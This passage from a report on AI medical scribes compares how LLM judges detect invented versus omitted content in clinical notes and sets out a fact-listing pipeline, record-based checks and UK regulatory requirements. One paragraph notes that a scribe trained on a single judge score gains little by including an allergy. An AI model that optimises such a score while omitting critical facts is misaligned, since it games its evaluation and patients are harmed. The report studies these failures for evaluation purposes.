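| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Swapping lay and medical terms | 7.2% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

Some clinicians removed symptoms that nothing in the visit supported, so review catches some unfounded entries. Other edits added details that the scribe may never have had, such as changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy". Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited and did not compare the final text with recordings, so their results do not show which errors clinicians missed.

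Taylor and colleagues propose tracking the share of unedited notes over time as an early sign that physicians are becoming less vigilant. A sudden rise would be a good reason to compare some of those notes with their recordings.

### Why omissions need a different check

A reviewer can check an added entry by looking for its support. If the note of the cough visit contains "heart sounds normal", the reviewer can search the recording for a heart examination and ask the doctor whether one was done in silence. An omission leaves no entry to check. If the note leaves out that the woman started lisinopril last month, every line in it may still be correct, and the reviewer will notice the gap only by remembering the fact or going back through the visit.

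Language models have particular trouble detecting omissions. In AbsenceBench, a non-medical test that Fox and colleagues cite, models compared an original document with an edited copy. They detected inserted text with F1 scores of 86% to 99.5%, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when they had to find deleted text.

Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes to test LLM judges. One note in each pair contained every fact on a list drawn from the transcript, and its counterpart had one error. The team wrote new lists because the reference notes in public datasets had errors. Removing a fact completely was difficult because notes repeat information, and 44% of attempts failed the team's checks. The main test used 293 pairs with an omission and 202 with added or altered content.

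The eight judge designs varied in three ways: whether the prompt covered only the transcript's support for the note or also important omissions, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and whether the researchers asked once or combined eight answers. The table shows four of the designs, including those with the best and worst results for each type of error.

| What the judge checked | Answer | Times asked | Paired result, added or altered content | Paired result, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
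|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes or no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The paired result is the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below its correct counterpart, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Across the eight designs, the results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

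A hospital has no correct version of a note to compare it with, so the last two columns are closer to practice. The design that did best on omissions in the paired comparison flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Requiring a yes-or-no answer about completeness produced many more flags, including on nearly a third of the complete notes.

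*Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a much better result. One judge's quality scores for summaries of patient records agreed closely with clinicians' scores (intraclass correlation of 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the judge took 22 seconds per summary instead of about ten minutes. The two findings are compatible because a judge can rank summaries much as clinicians do and still give the same score to two notes that differ by one allergy.

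Rewording the prompt made little difference. Composo, where Fox and colleagues work, uses a judge instructed not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction changed the judge's paired result on omissions from 0.52 to 0.51, and adding a request to report important omissions raised it to 0.56. One of the eight designs improved more when it used more computation before answering, from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of notes.

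The results also depended on the judge model. The main tests used a GPT-family judge. With a Gemini-family judge, one design flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and 2% of the complete ones. It still did far better on added or altered content, scoring 0.96 in the paired test compared with 0.68 for omissions. Both families therefore detected omissions less well than added or altered content, but only the GPT-family judge failed almost completely on single notes.

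### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of narrow ones. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest. About 38 facts remain for each consultation.
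3. A judge decides, for each fact, whether the note contains it.
4. The program flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

In the cough visit, the third step would include the question "Does the note record that she started lisinopril last month?" The judge then has specific content to look for.

The other method puts the same procedure into one prompt, which instructs a model to list the facts, check each one and score the note out of ten. The researchers ran the prompt three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two scores were below ten. An automatic prompt optimiser wrote the prompt, which worked poorly until the researchers let the model use enough computation to follow it.

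| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its importance | A score below ten |

Most of the improvement came from judging the facts separately. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Separate verdicts on a similar list raised it to 0.79.

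Both methods still miss most omissions. If 180 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the proportion that Taylor's physicians reported, then at the rates in the table the single prompt would flag about 66 of those notes and miss 114. It would also flag about 51 of the 820 notes without an omission. The pipeline would flag about 44 of the 180 notes and miss 136, and would flag about 22 of the other 820. The pipeline costs about ten times as much per note, but a clinician reviewing a note it flags knows which fact to look for.

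The rates changed sharply when the team tried the methods on 261 notes from its audit of three commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of the notes in which the audit had found none. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2% of these groups, respectively. Real notes leave out more than the specially completed ones did, so some of the flags in the second group may be omissions that the audit missed. After the researchers lowered the single prompt's threshold, it flagged 32.2% of the first group and 5.2% of the second. A hospital would have to set its own threshold using notes that people had checked.

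Both methods almost always fail to flag a fact that is missing from its proper section but appears elsewhere in the note. For example, "chest clear" might be missing from the Objective section while the assessment still mentions a cough with a clear chest. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single prompt flagged four. The loss is smaller because the information is still in the note, but a colleague who reads only the Objective section will not find it.

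The evidence that judges handle added content better than omissions is stronger than the evidence for the exact detection rates. The difference appeared in all eight designs and in a second model family. The exact rates depend on two flagging rules that the team chose after seeing some of the results, and on test material that was mostly built and verified by language models. A physician who didn't know which method had reached which verdict reviewed ten disputed notes and sided with the pipeline over the best of the eight designs in all ten, but he was also the study's lead author. Composo has released the prompts and the test notes.

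### What a judge's completeness score can hide

A vendor can measure completeness by having an LLM judge read the whole note and give it one score, but a note that omits a drug allergy may score as well as a complete one. A scribe trained on that score gets little reward for including the allergy, and a buyer who sees a high score learns little about what the notes leave out.

If the judge instead lists the facts and calculates the share present, the score falls when a note omits facts but, like any recall score, not when it contains an invented finding. When Fox and colleagues used the pipeline's verdicts this way, the paired result on added or altered content was 0.66, worse than any of the eight ordinary designs. Anyone using this score would need a separate check on grounding.

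Averaging also hides serious omissions. When the list has 38 facts, omitting one lowers the score by less than three percentage points, whether it is an allergy or a minor detail. Complete notes averaged 95.3% and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%, so no pass mark separated them well. On a smaller set of notes, a pass mark that wrongly flagged 2.1% of complete notes caught 7.6% of those with an omission. The rule about critical facts, applied to the same verdicts, caught 20.6% with the same false-alarm rate.

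### Checking a summary against the patient's record

The pipeline depends on a language model to identify which facts matter. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on clinicians' past decisions. They applied it to AI summaries of hospital stays, which draw on written records rather than recordings.

The team took 5,000 admissions that a clinician had summarised. GPT-5-mini labelled each of 2.9 million sentences in the notes by whether the summary reflected it directly, indirectly or not at all. The team then trained a smaller model to predict which sentences a clinician would use. For a new admission, this model selects the 100 sentences most likely to belong in the summary, and an LLM judge checks whether the AI's summary covers each one. The software flags the missing ones as possible omissions. The process takes less than 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents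 per summary.

For each of 25 admissions, two clinicians reviewed up to ten possible omissions from each of two systems, without knowing which system had found them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary from OmitEHR, compared with 3.3 from a system that used a language model to judge importance. Requiring only one clinician to agree was a lenient standard. Each item also came with an AI-written explanation of its context, which may have made some omissions seem more important. Both systems had the same advantages, so the comparison still favours OmitEHR.

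If clinicians habitually leave something important out of their summaries, a model trained on those summaries learns to treat it as unimportant. However, Lin and colleagues' software requires only sentences that appear in the source, so it does not reward guessing stock phrases, as comparison with a reference note can. But if a false diagnosis is already in the record, the software could require the summary to repeat it.

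*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction, from the summary back to the record. The system retrieves passages from the patient's record that are relevant to the statements in an AI-written text, and an LLM judge decides whether the record supports those statements. The final version of the paper appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025, according to PhysioNet, which hosts the test data.

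This method suits additions because the software can search for each statement. It works less well for a scribe's draft of a new visit, because an older record can confirm that the woman with the cough has high blood pressure, but not that a doctor listened to her chest today. The method also relies on the record being correct, so Chung and colleagues' system could accept an invented diagnosis that appears in an earlier note.

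### Controls an organisation can use

A scribe can link each entry to the words in the transcript that support it, so that the clinician does not have to search for them. Entries without a link then stand out. "Heart sounds normal" would have no link if nobody mentioned the finding aloud, and the software could hold the entry until the doctor confirmed having done the examination. But *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* warns that a citation is not in itself evidence of support. If the note wrongly included the withdrawn thumb splint, for instance, the link would still lead to a real mention of it. Links also cannot reveal omissions, and they stop working once the organisation deletes the transcript.

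Explicit "not discussed" fields may help with omissions. AbsenceBench found that models recovered much of their lost performance when a marker was inserted wherever text was missing. Fox and colleagues point out that an evaluator can't add such markers to an ordinary note without already knowing where the gaps are. But for a few predictable items, such as drug allergies, a "not mentioned in the recording" line marks the place in advance, and a judge can check it against the transcript. None of these studies tested such fields in clinical notes, so the benefit is an inference.

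Attestation, a signed statement that the clinician has reviewed the note, has the weakest evidence. It makes responsibility clear, but the physicians in Biro's study also approved each message by sending it, and more than a third sent the flawed ones unedited. Asking the clinician to confirm particular entries, such as examination findings with no support in the recording, would at least direct attention to likely fabrications, although a long series of confirmations could become as automatic as a single signature.

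Buyers can set separate minimum scores for grounding and completeness, so that a high completeness score cannot offset invented content. Ontario had no minimum for accuracy when it approved its 20 vendors. The argument for separate minimums is based on how the scores are calculated and on the judges' uneven performance, not on a trial of purchasing rules. The completeness test should also require each critical fact, because a note that omits an allergy can still pass on its average score.

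After deployment, the organisation can compare a sample of signed notes with their recordings. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare errors. If 1% of notes contain a certain error, reviewers must check about 300 notes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They can find more errors by concentrating on entries where mistakes are common or dangerous. In Guo's study, clinicians most often changed orders, symptoms, medicines and diagnoses. In Taylor's study, the errors that physicians rated most serious included a wrong dose and a false statement that a patient had diabetes.

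Reviewers can easily test for fabrication by including visits without a physical examination or a blood pressure reading. They also need a random sample, because a targeted one cannot give an overall error rate, and a written standard. In a vendor's study cited by Fox and colleagues, ten clinicians agreed only modestly about which of an automated judge's flags were genuine.

### Requirements in the United Kingdom

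According to Atiku, two clinical safety standards apply in addition to NHS England's rule that users must check every draft. DCB0129 covers the supplier's safety evidence, and DCB0160 covers the safety documentation of the organisation that deploys the product. The standards require both parties to consider the risks in advance, but do not specify how a clinician should check a particular note for invented findings.

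Accounts differ on when an AI scribe becomes a medical device. Atiku, whose search of official documents ended in May 2026, reports that a product's classification changes when it moves from transcription to summarisation. The MHRA, which regulates medical devices in the UK, looks instead at the manufacturer's intended purpose, and some tools that go beyond transcription by suggesting clinical codes can remain administrative rather than become medical devices.

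The MHRA's position carries more weight because the MHRA is the regulator. A buyer should ask for the manufacturer's written statement of intended purpose and check whether the product has features that suggest diagnoses or treatment. The intended purpose and features determine which device rules apply, but the buyer still has to test the notes because a product intended only for administrative use can add a diagnosis by mistake.
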